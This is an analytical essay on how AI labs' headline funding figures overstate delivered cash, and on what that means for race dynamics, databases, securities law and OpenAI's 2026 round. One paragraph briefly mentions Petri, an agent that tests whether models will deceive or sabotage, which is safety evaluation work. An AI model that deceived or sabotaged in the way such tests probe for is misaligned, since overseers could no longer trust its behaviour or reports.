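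A large funding round could weaken this kind of trust, since a lab that has just raised $122 billion to buy more compute hardly looks ready to stop. But a lab can leave the money unspent, so rivals can learn more from computing contracts it can't cancel.

In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, firms can pause development and restart it. In one possible outcome, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle and then waits, while any firm behind it develops at full speed. A firm that is behind adds no danger until it overtakes the leader, because risk in the model depends only on the most advanced AI.

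Mistaken beliefs could upset this arrangement. If two firms are level but one thinks it is still behind, that firm will keep developing at full speed and push the frontier forward. A funding total is a poor guide to who is ahead today, because the money mostly pays for future models. But labs keep their unreleased models secret, so their rivals may have little other evidence. Ding also lists a 2026 paper by Biais and colleagues among the papers that model restraint as depending on how much rivals can observe.

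Being behind can also be a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of going first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait so that rivals do the risky experimenting for them.

### When extra money makes a lab safer

More money for AI labs does not necessarily mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

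Dividing the same total among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm spends a larger share of its money on speed. For example, two firms with $50 billion each might spend 40% on speed, leaving $60 billion in total for safety, while five firms with $20 billion each might spend 60% on speed, leaving $40 billion.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, they expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race despite the expected harm because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

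Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can also reduce the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms use some of them for safety. Above the critical number, extra resources increase that risk. A regulator that limited every lab's compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few competitors, even though it would arrive later.

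The resources in this model are real, whereas an inflated figure includes money that a lab may never get. Rivals may prepare for a faster competitor, but the lab can't spend money it doesn't have on safety work. In a market with few firms, where real money would lower the risk, an inflated figure could alarm competitors without lowering it. The problem is smaller if the money eventually arrives, as SoftBank's $30 billion for OpenAI did.

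Another kind of announcement could slow the race. In the same model, when a firm convincingly commits to greater safety and slower development, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. A promise the firm could easily drop would not have this effect, just as a letter of intent carries less weight than cash.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, participants chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at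 the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied companies split the prize.

Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

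Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general appetite for risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held up. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and the researchers found a difference only when they compared these groups with a 10% group they added later.

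The results that bear on racing come from analyses that they had not planned in advance. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The estimated coefficient was 0.607, which means that an opponent's Unsafe move went with about 1.8 times the odds of an Unsafe reply. For someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65%. (This applies to participants who had themselves just played Safe and were in an average position.)

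| Analysis | Opponent's last move was Unsafe | Each step further ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the participant's first-round choice | +0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With the participant's first-round choice | +0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Statistical model registered in advance | +0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

A positive number in the table means more Unsafe play. In the model the researchers registered in advance to test the prediction about risk appetite, the effect of the opponent's move is less than half as large and just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

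The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, despite the study's title. The coefficient for race position is significant in only one of the three analyses, which covers participants after a round in which both players chose Safe. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead suggest slightly more Unsafe play the further ahead they were. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that one move may not have caused the next, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

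Even a strong result would have been limited evidence about funding announcements. Participants saw their opponent's actual moves and exact position after every round, and nobody could bluff. A lab that reads about a rival's funding round learns about money that may arrive in stages and may not improve the rival's models until years later. The participants were also individuals risking small winnings, with no board, investors or customers to answer to.

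A closer test would give each player a budget, let some players announce a larger budget than they have, and show the announcement to a random half of their opponents. Chatbots would be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had advanced language models play the same game and found that they used more extreme strategies than people did.

### How companies have responded

To show that a real lab reacted to a rival's funding, we would want a decision that the lab made soon after the announcement and for which it cited the figure. We would also want to rule out better explanations, such as the rival's latest model or growing customer demand.

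Executives have talked about falling behind in more general terms on earnings calls and in interviews. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in his September 2025 interview, accepting that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars but saying it would be worse to be late to superintelligence. Neither man based his argument on how much a rival had raised.

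Meta's capital spending forecast for 2026 is about twice its forecast for 2025. Rivals announced very large sums during the same period, so the timing is consistent with a race. It is also consistent with rising demand and the higher equipment prices that Meta had cited for an earlier increase.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other. Anthropic announced its round less than two months after OpenAI closed its own, and by July OpenAI had reportedly raised its target for compute spending by a quarter. But Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, so it needed more capacity for its customers whatever OpenAI did, and OpenAI may have been planning for more customers too.

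When a lab makes a decision soon after a funding announcement, the timing is weak evidence that the announcement influenced it, because funding news is so common. By The Next Web's count, Nvidia alone joined a private funding round about every five days in early 2026. Almost any decision a lab made that spring came within a week of a rival or supplier announcing a large number.

Labs have reacted more visibly to each other's models and research. In December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem also began within days of a rumour about someone else's breakthrough. In both cases OpenAI could reassign people and computers it already had, which is much quicker than raising money for more.

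According to Axios, Anthropic used to pause the development of potentially dangerous models, but will no longer do so if a competitor has released a comparable or better one. This resembles what Armstrong and colleagues predicted a leader would do with a rival close behind. However, a competitor could not trigger the condition by announcing a funding round, because it depends on a released model.

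The heads of rival labs have called for restraint despite enormous funding rounds. In September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. These statements are weak evidence about what the labs will do, because the labs give up little until one of them actually slows down.

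Some people doubt that competition makes labs careless. Rinehart (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given labs powerful incentives to build better tools for aligning them. One example is Petri, an AI agent that puts other models through realistic conversations to see whether they will deceive or sabotage. If safety tests help a lab release a product sooner or sell more of it, a lab that is behind gains little by skipping them. But when a test finds a problem that would take months to fix, the lab will still be tempted to release the model without fixing it.

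The best record of a lab reacting to rivals' money is still Musk's 2015 email, which asked for a larger launch figure so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He gave that reason long before his lawsuit against OpenAI, when he had no legal case to support. His proposal changed the announcement far more than the lab's spending, but OpenAI did spend more when it heard that DeepMind might outbid it for its staff.

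## How far do funding figures misstate the pace of AI development?

A lab watching its rivals wants to know how much money they have and how fast that amount is growing. Inflated funding figures can overstate the amount and still give an accurate growth rate.

Suppose a lab receives $10 billion in cash one year and $20 billion the next. If its headline figures are 1.25 times the cash in both years, they come to $12.5 billion and $25 billion. Both are too high, but they double, as the cash did. If the ratio rises to 2.5 in the second year, the headline figures quadruple, from $12.5 billion to $50 billion, although the cash only doubled.

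With *C* for delivered cash and *r* for the ratio of the headline figure to that cash, the headline figure grows by a factor of

(*r*₂ ÷ *r*₁) × (*C*₂ ÷ *C*₁)

If the ratio of announced funding to money received stays constant, announcements still show the correct growth rate. Growth looks faster than it is when the ratio rises and slower when it falls. For example, a lab that spends a year collecting old pledges and announces nothing new will seem to have stopped growing.

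The ratio of money announced to money paid rose between OpenAI's last two big rounds. Investors had paid all of the $40 billion round of 2025 by the end of that year. Of the $122 billion announced in 2026, they had paid between $45 billion and $87 billion by December. The headline figure tripled, while the cash grew by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.2. If Amazon pays its conditional $35 billion in 2027 or 2028, announcements will understate the cash OpenAI receives that year, because it may have announced nothing.

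### How the databases count a round

The funding totals most people see come from research firms that add up hundreds or thousands of rounds. These firms have to decide when to count a pledge as funding, and they don't all use the same rule.

CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) uses unusually strict rules for counting investment. It counts each stage of an investment only in the quarter when that stage is paid, and it leaves out money that depends on a milestone until the money arrives. If a company has received $8 million of a conditional $20 million, the report records $8 million. It also leaves out loans, except convertible notes.

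CB Insights' list of the largest American deals in the first quarter of 2026 counts OpenAI's deal at the full $122 billion. Investors can have paid at most $57 billion of that by March 31: $15 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia if it paid everything at once, and $12 billion from the smaller investors. SoftBank's first $10 billion was not due until April 1. By its own rules, CB Insights should have put total US funding for the quarter at no more than $171 billion, not $236 billion. The increase over the previous quarter would then have been at most 66%, not 129%.

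CB Insights' comparison with the year before may be further off. The company now gives $65.2 billion for the first quarter of 2025. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2025* (2025), a joint report by the data company PitchBook and the American venture capital association, gave $91.5 billion, including all $40 billion of OpenAI's round. The $26 billion gap would make sense if CB Insights had followed its rule that time and left OpenAI's later instalments out of the quarter.

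PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) put American funding for the first quarter of 2026 at $267.2 billion, again counting OpenAI's round at full size. Funding grew 2.9-fold in a year by PitchBook's count and 3.6-fold by CB Insights'. CB Insights has stricter rules but reports faster growth, probably because it applied those rules in only one of the two years. PitchBook's totals are higher in both years, but it at least treats OpenAI consistently.

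PitchBook's published methodology has no rule for money that is paid in instalments or subject to conditions. *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (GamesBeat, 2026) reports that PitchBook counted a round by Elon Musk's company xAI at $20 billion. CB Insights counted the same round at $7.5 billion, and the difference may be because PitchBook includes deals that are partly debt. PitchBook's help pages say it ignores an option to buy shares until the holder uses it, because an option doesn't give anyone ownership. But PitchBook counted Amazon's remaining $35 billion, which is partly such an option.

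PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) warns that many of the largest rounds come in tranches or include earlier commitments, and that media headlines overstated the new money in Anthropic's $65 billion round. Its own totals still include the full $65 billion. It puts American venture funding in the first half of 2026 at $412.7 billion, 29% more than in all of 2025. Without OpenAI's conditional $35 billion and Anthropic's earlier $15 billion, the half-year total is $362.7 billion, which is still a record and 14% more than the 2025 total.

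The figure for global AI investment in Stanford University's annual AI Index rose from $253 billion in 2024 to $581 billion in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). That total includes not only venture funding but also acquisitions, which mostly pay a company's old shareholders and buy no new chips.

Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) republishes a narrower series from the same source. The series counts only outside funding for private companies, so it excludes listed companies and whatever firms spend on their own research and data centres. Google DeepMind adds nothing to the total, however many models it trains, because Alphabet funds it.

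Instalments distort funding totals less when the totals cover longer periods. The European Patent Office's *How are the Deep Tech Finder startup activity indicators* describes a total of the amounts start-ups received from 2020 to 2024. Over five years, investors will have paid or abandoned most of their early pledges, so the quarter in which a database recorded them matters much less.

### One round in a quarterly total

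A single announcement can reverse the apparent direction of the whole market. *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, put global venture investment at $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $227.4 billion in the second, a fall of 32%. Without OpenAI's $122 billion in the first quarter, investment rose by 8%. But the second quarter included a very large sum for Anthropic, and if we exclude both companies from both quarters at their announced sizes, investment fell by 10%.

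Annual comparisons can also depend on one round. Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, counted $73.6 billion for generative AI companies in the first three quarters of 2025, against $37.2 billion in all of 2024. At that pace, funding for the full year would have been 2.6 times the 2024 total. Struta noted that OpenAI's $40 billion round had "inflated the total" for the first quarter. Without that round, full-year funding at the same pace would have been only 1.2 times the 2024 total.

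Crunchbase's total for the third quarter of 2025 depended less on one company. *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025) reported worldwide venture funding of $97 billion, of which Anthropic raised $13 billion, or about 13%. But for all of 2025, 0.05% of deals, or about eight, accounted for half of the American total, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q4 2025* (2026).

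Analysts often deal with this by dropping the largest rounds. Without the five largest deals in each period, PitchBook's first-quarter total rose 68%, from $42.5 billion in 2025 to $71.6 billion in 2026. In GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026), PitchBook's head of research, Nizar Tarhuni, argued that record headlines were hiding "how little has changed for the rest of venture". He was referring to stock market listings and the difficulty of raising money outside the top tier, and he may be right about those, but 68% more money in a year is not a small change. Dropping the largest rounds also overcorrects for inflated headline figures, since OpenAI did receive tens of billions of dollars. It would be better to keep those rounds but count only the cash each company received in the period.

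The definition of an AI company affects the funding total more than any of this. For the same three quarters of 2025 in which Struta found $73.6 billion, PitchBook's *Q3 2025 AI VC Trends Preview* (2025) gives quarterly totals that add up to $176.5 billion, because it counts AI companies of every kind. Both firms can still measure growth correctly if each keeps to its own definition.

Databases also miss deals that companies report late. Hathaway's *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases* found that the first revision of a year's data typically added 14% to early-stage funding and 11% to later-stage funding. The newest year therefore looks too small beside older ones, which makes growth look slower. This effect is slight for AI labs because databases don't miss a round as large as $122 billion. In April, KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) gave a total of $330.9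 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and that total had risen by less than 1% in the firm's next report in July.

### Measures that are harder to inflate

A listed company's cash-flow statement shows what it paid for buildings and equipment during the year, and outside auditors check it. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. This measure's main weakness is that it covers every kind of building and equipment and isn't adjusted for price changes, so higher memory chip prices look like an expansion.

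Counting chips instead of dollars avoids the price problem. According to the AI Index, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while even the Index's broad investment total grew only 2.3-fold in 2025. Capacity can grow faster than this total because each generation of chips does more work per dollar, and because big companies pay for much of their capacity out of profits.

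Installed chips need electricity to run, so power in operation is a good check on both. A summary of the Index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at its peak. The commitments Altman listed in October 2025 total about 30 gigawatts, roughly equal to that worldwide capacity.

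| Measure | Period | Growth | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's headline figures | 2025 to 2026 | 3.1-fold | Include a conditional $35 billion |
| OpenAI's delivered cash from those rounds | 2025 to 2026 | 1.1-fold to 2.2-fold | Nvidia's payments are unclear |
| Global AI investment | 2024 to 2025 | 2.3-fold | Includes acquisitions |
| Alphabet's capital spending | 2024 to 2025 | 1.7-fold | Covers more than AI |
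| Meta's capital spending (midpoints of its forecasts) | 2025 to 2026 | 2.0-fold | A forecast, though for a year nearly over |
| World AI computing capacity | Each year since 2022 | 3.3-fold | Some chips may be waiting for power |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | 2025 to 2026 | 12-fold | Includes sales through cloud partners at full price |

Rivals ultimately care about capability, which is also the hardest measure to compare with funding. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a score of 174 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 87.

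Models have tended to improve by similar steps each time their training compute grows by the same factor, so we can roughly estimate how a funding error would change a rival's expectations. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 5 points to a model's score. If a lab doubles its compute but a rival believes the lab has quadrupled it, the rival expects a gain of 10 points instead of 5. If the rival instead overestimates the lab's compute by a factor of 2.5 every year, it expects a score about 7 points too high each year but still gets the yearly gain right.

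### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's funding rounds understated how fast its business was growing. In its securities filing of November 2, 2026, the company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up about twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The funding it announced grew less than sixfold, from $16.5 billion in 2025 to $95 billion in 2026.

Before the filing, outsiders relied on the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note from June, Rolfes (2026) reported that the run rate rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, with $50 billion expected by the end of June. Like a headline figure, a run rate can mislead, because it is based on the best month so far and includes revenue the company has not yet earned. Rolfes expected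 recognised revenue of only $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026.

In this case the run rate gave a good estimate of revenue. Its climb from $30 billion to $50 billion between April and June implies revenue of about $10 billion for the quarter. Third-quarter revenue was about 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, which puts the second quarter at about $11.6 billion. The same method gives about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic's revenue for the year had reached about $33 billion by the end of September, and it will pass the top of Rolfes's range if fourth-quarter revenue is two thirds of third-quarter revenue.

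Rolfes also pointed out that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, including the cloud company's share. He wondered, too, how much of the revenue came from Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic. Allowing for both, he thought the $47 billion run rate might be closer to $25 billion to $35 billion. Even if the run rate is overstated, the twelvefold growth is about right unless the share of such sales changed a great deal over the year.

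Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion that it has agreed to spend over many years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about seven times the $126.8 billion that, by Rolfes's count, the company had raised in its entire history, and equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Adding these commitments to funds raised would mix money going out with money coming in, and would count some dollars twice. If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, the total would be $20 billion, although Anthropic had only $10 billion to spend.

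Some commitments are also easy to cancel. Rolfes describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029. The payments total about $44 billion from July 2026, when the full price took effect. But either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment is only about $3.75 billion. Rolfes estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay but is still a small fraction of $44 billion.

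### Does the inflation matter?

There is a good case that funding figures hardly misstate the pace of AI development. The world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year, and the best models have kept improving. American venture funding for the first half of 2026 was a record even without the doubtful $50 billion. A rival that took every headline figure at face value would have correctly concluded that AI was advancing very fast, and might even have underestimated Anthropic.

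Funding rounds are also becoming less important to what a successful lab can do. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, so customers covered about 97% of its operating costs. When investors paid for most of a lab's compute, misstating its funding also misstated its compute. A lab that pays for most of its compute from sales can run far more chips than its latest round would buy, so rivals should study its revenue first.

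The figures can still mislead about which lab is ahead. In the summer of 2026, PitchBook-NVCA credited OpenAI with $181.9 billion raised to date and Anthropic with $124.3 billion, which would suggest that OpenAI was comfortably in front. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion from OpenAI's total cuts its funding lead from 46% to 18%. Rolfes put Anthropic ahead on revenue run rate in June, at $47 billion against $25 billion to $33 billion for OpenAI, although the two companies count their sales differently and his lowest adjusted estimate for Anthropic would bring them level. In mid-November, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in capability.

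Funding figures are even less reliable as a guide to timing. A headline figure is announced on one date, but the money may arrive over three years and the computing capacity later still. At Abilene, the most advanced of OpenAI's Stargate sites, only a quarter of the planned capacity was running about two years after construction began, by Epoch AI's corrected estimate. A rival that rushed out a model in early 2026 to get ahead of the computers OpenAI's new funding round would pay for would have been reacting to data centres that mostly had not been built. Inflated figures seem most likely to do damage here, because decisions about testing and release can depend on a difference of months, and a total that is accurate for 2029 can greatly overstate what a company will have by next spring.

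### What forecasters use

Forecasts of AI progress could spread these errors to governments and the public if they took announced funding as an input. An error in level would do limited harm. If a forecaster overstates compute by a factor of 2.5 and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the predicted date of any milestone that depends on compute comes out too early by

ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 0.77 years

or about nine months. An error in growth is worse. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 years if compute doubles every year, but only 3.3 years if a forecaster mistakes the doubling for a quadrupling.

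The best-known forecasts mostly avoid the problem. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when training a transformative AI would become affordable. She assumed that developers would be willing to spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years up to a limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) looked instead for physical limits in electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the speed of communication between chips.

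*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, came with a compute forecast based on chip production capacity and expected improvements in chip performance. It projected growth of about 2.25-fold a year, well below the 3.3-fold that the AI Index has since reported, so funding figures do not appear to have inflated the forecast. When the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026, its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

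Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) drew on announced and rumoured plans to argue that a trillion-dollar computing cluster was possible by 2030. These included a reported $100 billion data centre that OpenAI and Microsoft never built together. The essay also relied on Nvidia's sales and the capital spending of the big technology companies, which kept rising, so the collapse of that plan barely weakened its forecast.

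## What keeps the figures in check, and when does a small number pay?

American law gives some protection to people who rely on a funding announcement when they buy a lab's shares. Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling shares. It also forbids omissions that make the rest of a statement misleading.

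The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In March 2018 the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating its technology and finances. Steven Peikin, then co-director of enforcement, said there was "no exemption from the anti-fraud provisions" just because a company was private or the media were excited about it.

Courts call a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its size. Multiplying each pledge by its chance of payment follows the same logic. By that standard, a possible $35 billion investment would matter to most of a lab's investors even if it were fairly unlikely.

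A company can announce a very large total without breaking the rule. "Up to $100 billion" is true of any plan with that ceiling, however little the investor ends up paying. Courts also tend to treat vague optimism, such as a boast about extraordinary interest from investors, as sales talk. Anyone who brings a case under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly.

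In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths, comparing a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who says only that he had dessert. A lab can therefore usually say nothing about its payment schedule, but it would run a legal risk if it told investors it had received $110 billion when it had received nothing.

Only people who bought or sold shares can sue for damages under the rule. An engineer who accepts shares as pay may count as a buyer. A rival that rushed out a model or a government that enlarged its AI budget because of an inflated figure would have no claim. The rule therefore does little to protect the readers whose reactions could speed up the race.

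### "Funding secured"

The best-known enforcement case over exaggerated funding involves Elon Musk. On August 7, 2018, he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, with "Funding secured." According to the SEC, Tesla's shares rose more than 6%, but Musk had not discussed specific terms with any potential backer. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, and he stepped down as chairman for at least three years.

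Tesla investors also sued over the tweet, and their case shows that a false statement about funding doesn't guarantee that investors will win damages. The judge ruled before the trial that the tweet was untrue and that Musk had been reckless. Musk testified that he believed Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had promised its support, and in February 2023 the jury found him not liable.

A company that says it has "secured" money is claiming that the money is already available. OpenAI described Nvidia's 2025 letter of intent by saying that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion", which is only a plan. To prove that statement false, an investor would have to show that Nvidia never had the intention.

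### What companies have to file

A listed company must report a material agreement outside its ordinary business within four business days, even if the agreement is conditional. This rule doesn't cover non-binding letters of intent, which are the weakest pledges.

Whether an agreement is material depends on the size of the company that files the report. A $1 billion pledge could be most of a small lab's funding but negligible for Amazon. The SEC lets companies redact contract terms that they keep confidential and that are not material to their own investors. Amazon could therefore redact the milestone for its remaining $35 billion investment in OpenAI, even though the milestone could determine when OpenAI receives the money.

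Private companies often have to report their share sales too. Under the most common exemption for private sales, a company sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The company lists the total offering, the amount sold and the amount left to sell. An investor counts as a buyer once irrevocably committed, so "sold" can include money that has not arrived. Some companies avoid the form by relying on a different exemption.

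A stock market listing adds much more scrutiny. The company must publish a filing with its audited accounts, main risks and large contracts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. If the filing contains a material error, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. The banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they checked the filing carefully. Anthropic's filing disclosed revenue and contract terms that outsiders had previously had to estimate. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, so the public can't yet read its accounts.

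### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

OpenAI never published a target for the funding round it began in September 2026. The reported targets come from press articles that cite investors, documents and unnamed sources. The law may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't publish one, because a company selling shares privately can't advertise them to the public unless it verifies that every buyer is wealthy or experienced enough to qualify.

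According to early reports, investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By the end of September, Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI aimed to raise $30 billion or more at about $1.4 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*). Some investors objected to the price. In late October, OpenAI reportedly lowered it to $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

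The reported target fell to $20bn a week later. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relayed a Financial Times report that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and OpenAI would get an option to lease computing capacity in the region.

Investors wired OpenAI about $11 billion on November 6, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation on television that day.

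| Date in 2026 | Size of the round | Valuation before new money | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 29 | $30 billion or more | About $1.4 trillion | Reported target |
| October 22 | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | Reported target |
| October 30 | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Reported target |
| November 6 | About $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion | Cash reported; valuation confirmed by OpenAI |
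| December 1 | About $11 billion secured, up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | Reported; more time for investors to commit |

Friar also said that the higher valuation came from a media report, not from OpenAI (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Her denial is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had first sought $1.5 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026), and the Financial Times based its report of the price cut on documents it had seen. Still, OpenAI may never have stated the figure publicly.

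Even the amount received is uncertain. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., November 12, 2026) relayed a post citing CNBC for a total of $15 billion, but the Financial Times still put it at about $11 billion on December 1. The larger figure may have included money that investors had pledged but not yet paid.

### How a missed target becomes a sign of weakness

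The same $11 billion can look like a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. Friar compared the new valuation with March's and found it almost 50% higher, while journalists compared the cash with the first reported target and found that OpenAI had raised 37% of it. Two headlines from the technology site Futurism show how the second comparison spread. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) covered the shortfall in early November, and *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) followed a month later. Without a publicly known target, raising $11 billion at a much higher valuation would probably have seemed like good news.

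How much a missed target reveals about a lab depends on how often strong labs miss theirs. Suppose investors think a lab is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a good market, strong labs fill a large round 90% of the time and weak labs 40% of the time. A filled round raises the probability that the lab is strong to 69%, and a missed one lowers it to 14%. In a falling market, strong labs might fill the round only 50% of the time and weak labs 10%. A miss then lowers the probability only to 36%, because many strong labs miss too.

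OpenAI was raising money in a falling market, with the Nasdaq 7.8% below its October 6 record by October 30. But Anthropic went public in the same market and sold far more shares, so the market doesn't fully explain OpenAI's difficulty. (Landymore puts Anthropic's proceeds at $81 billion, while Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, gives more than $100 billion.) Anthropic also had to accept a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the expected $2 trillion or so, but it found buyers despite taking a larger cut than OpenAI.

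A shortfall can also make the next investor harder to persuade. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved. Anyone who believes them has good reason to wait for the listing, which OpenAI now reportedly plans for the first half of 2027. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. In the data centre example, by contrast, a large pledge persuaded each backer that the others would pay.

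Pritchard (2026) noted in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that, with Anthropic now listed, investors can check OpenAI's price against a rival with public accounts. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including share-based pay, against $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the quarter, and told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times the 2026 figure.

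The shortfall matters less for OpenAI's computing plans than the headlines suggest. The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, the $19 billion gap between the first reported target and the money received would have covered about five months. The loss of confidence could hurt OpenAI more, since it will need to raise money again.

### Reasons to announce less

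A lab might also choose a smaller number from the start. Dilution, the most familiar reason to do so, hardly matters at these valuations. Raising $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion pre-money valuation would have given new investors 2.1% of OpenAI, compared with 2.3% at $1.25 trillion. A start-up worth $100 million before the round that raises $50 million gives up a third of its equity, so it has a much better reason not to seek a large total.

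Conditional pledges can be more expensive than they look. Amazon may still buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares at February's price. At the autumn price, those shares would be worth at least $51 billion, and the difference of at least $16 billion would come out of other shareholders' stakes. A smaller pledge would have left Amazon less to gain.

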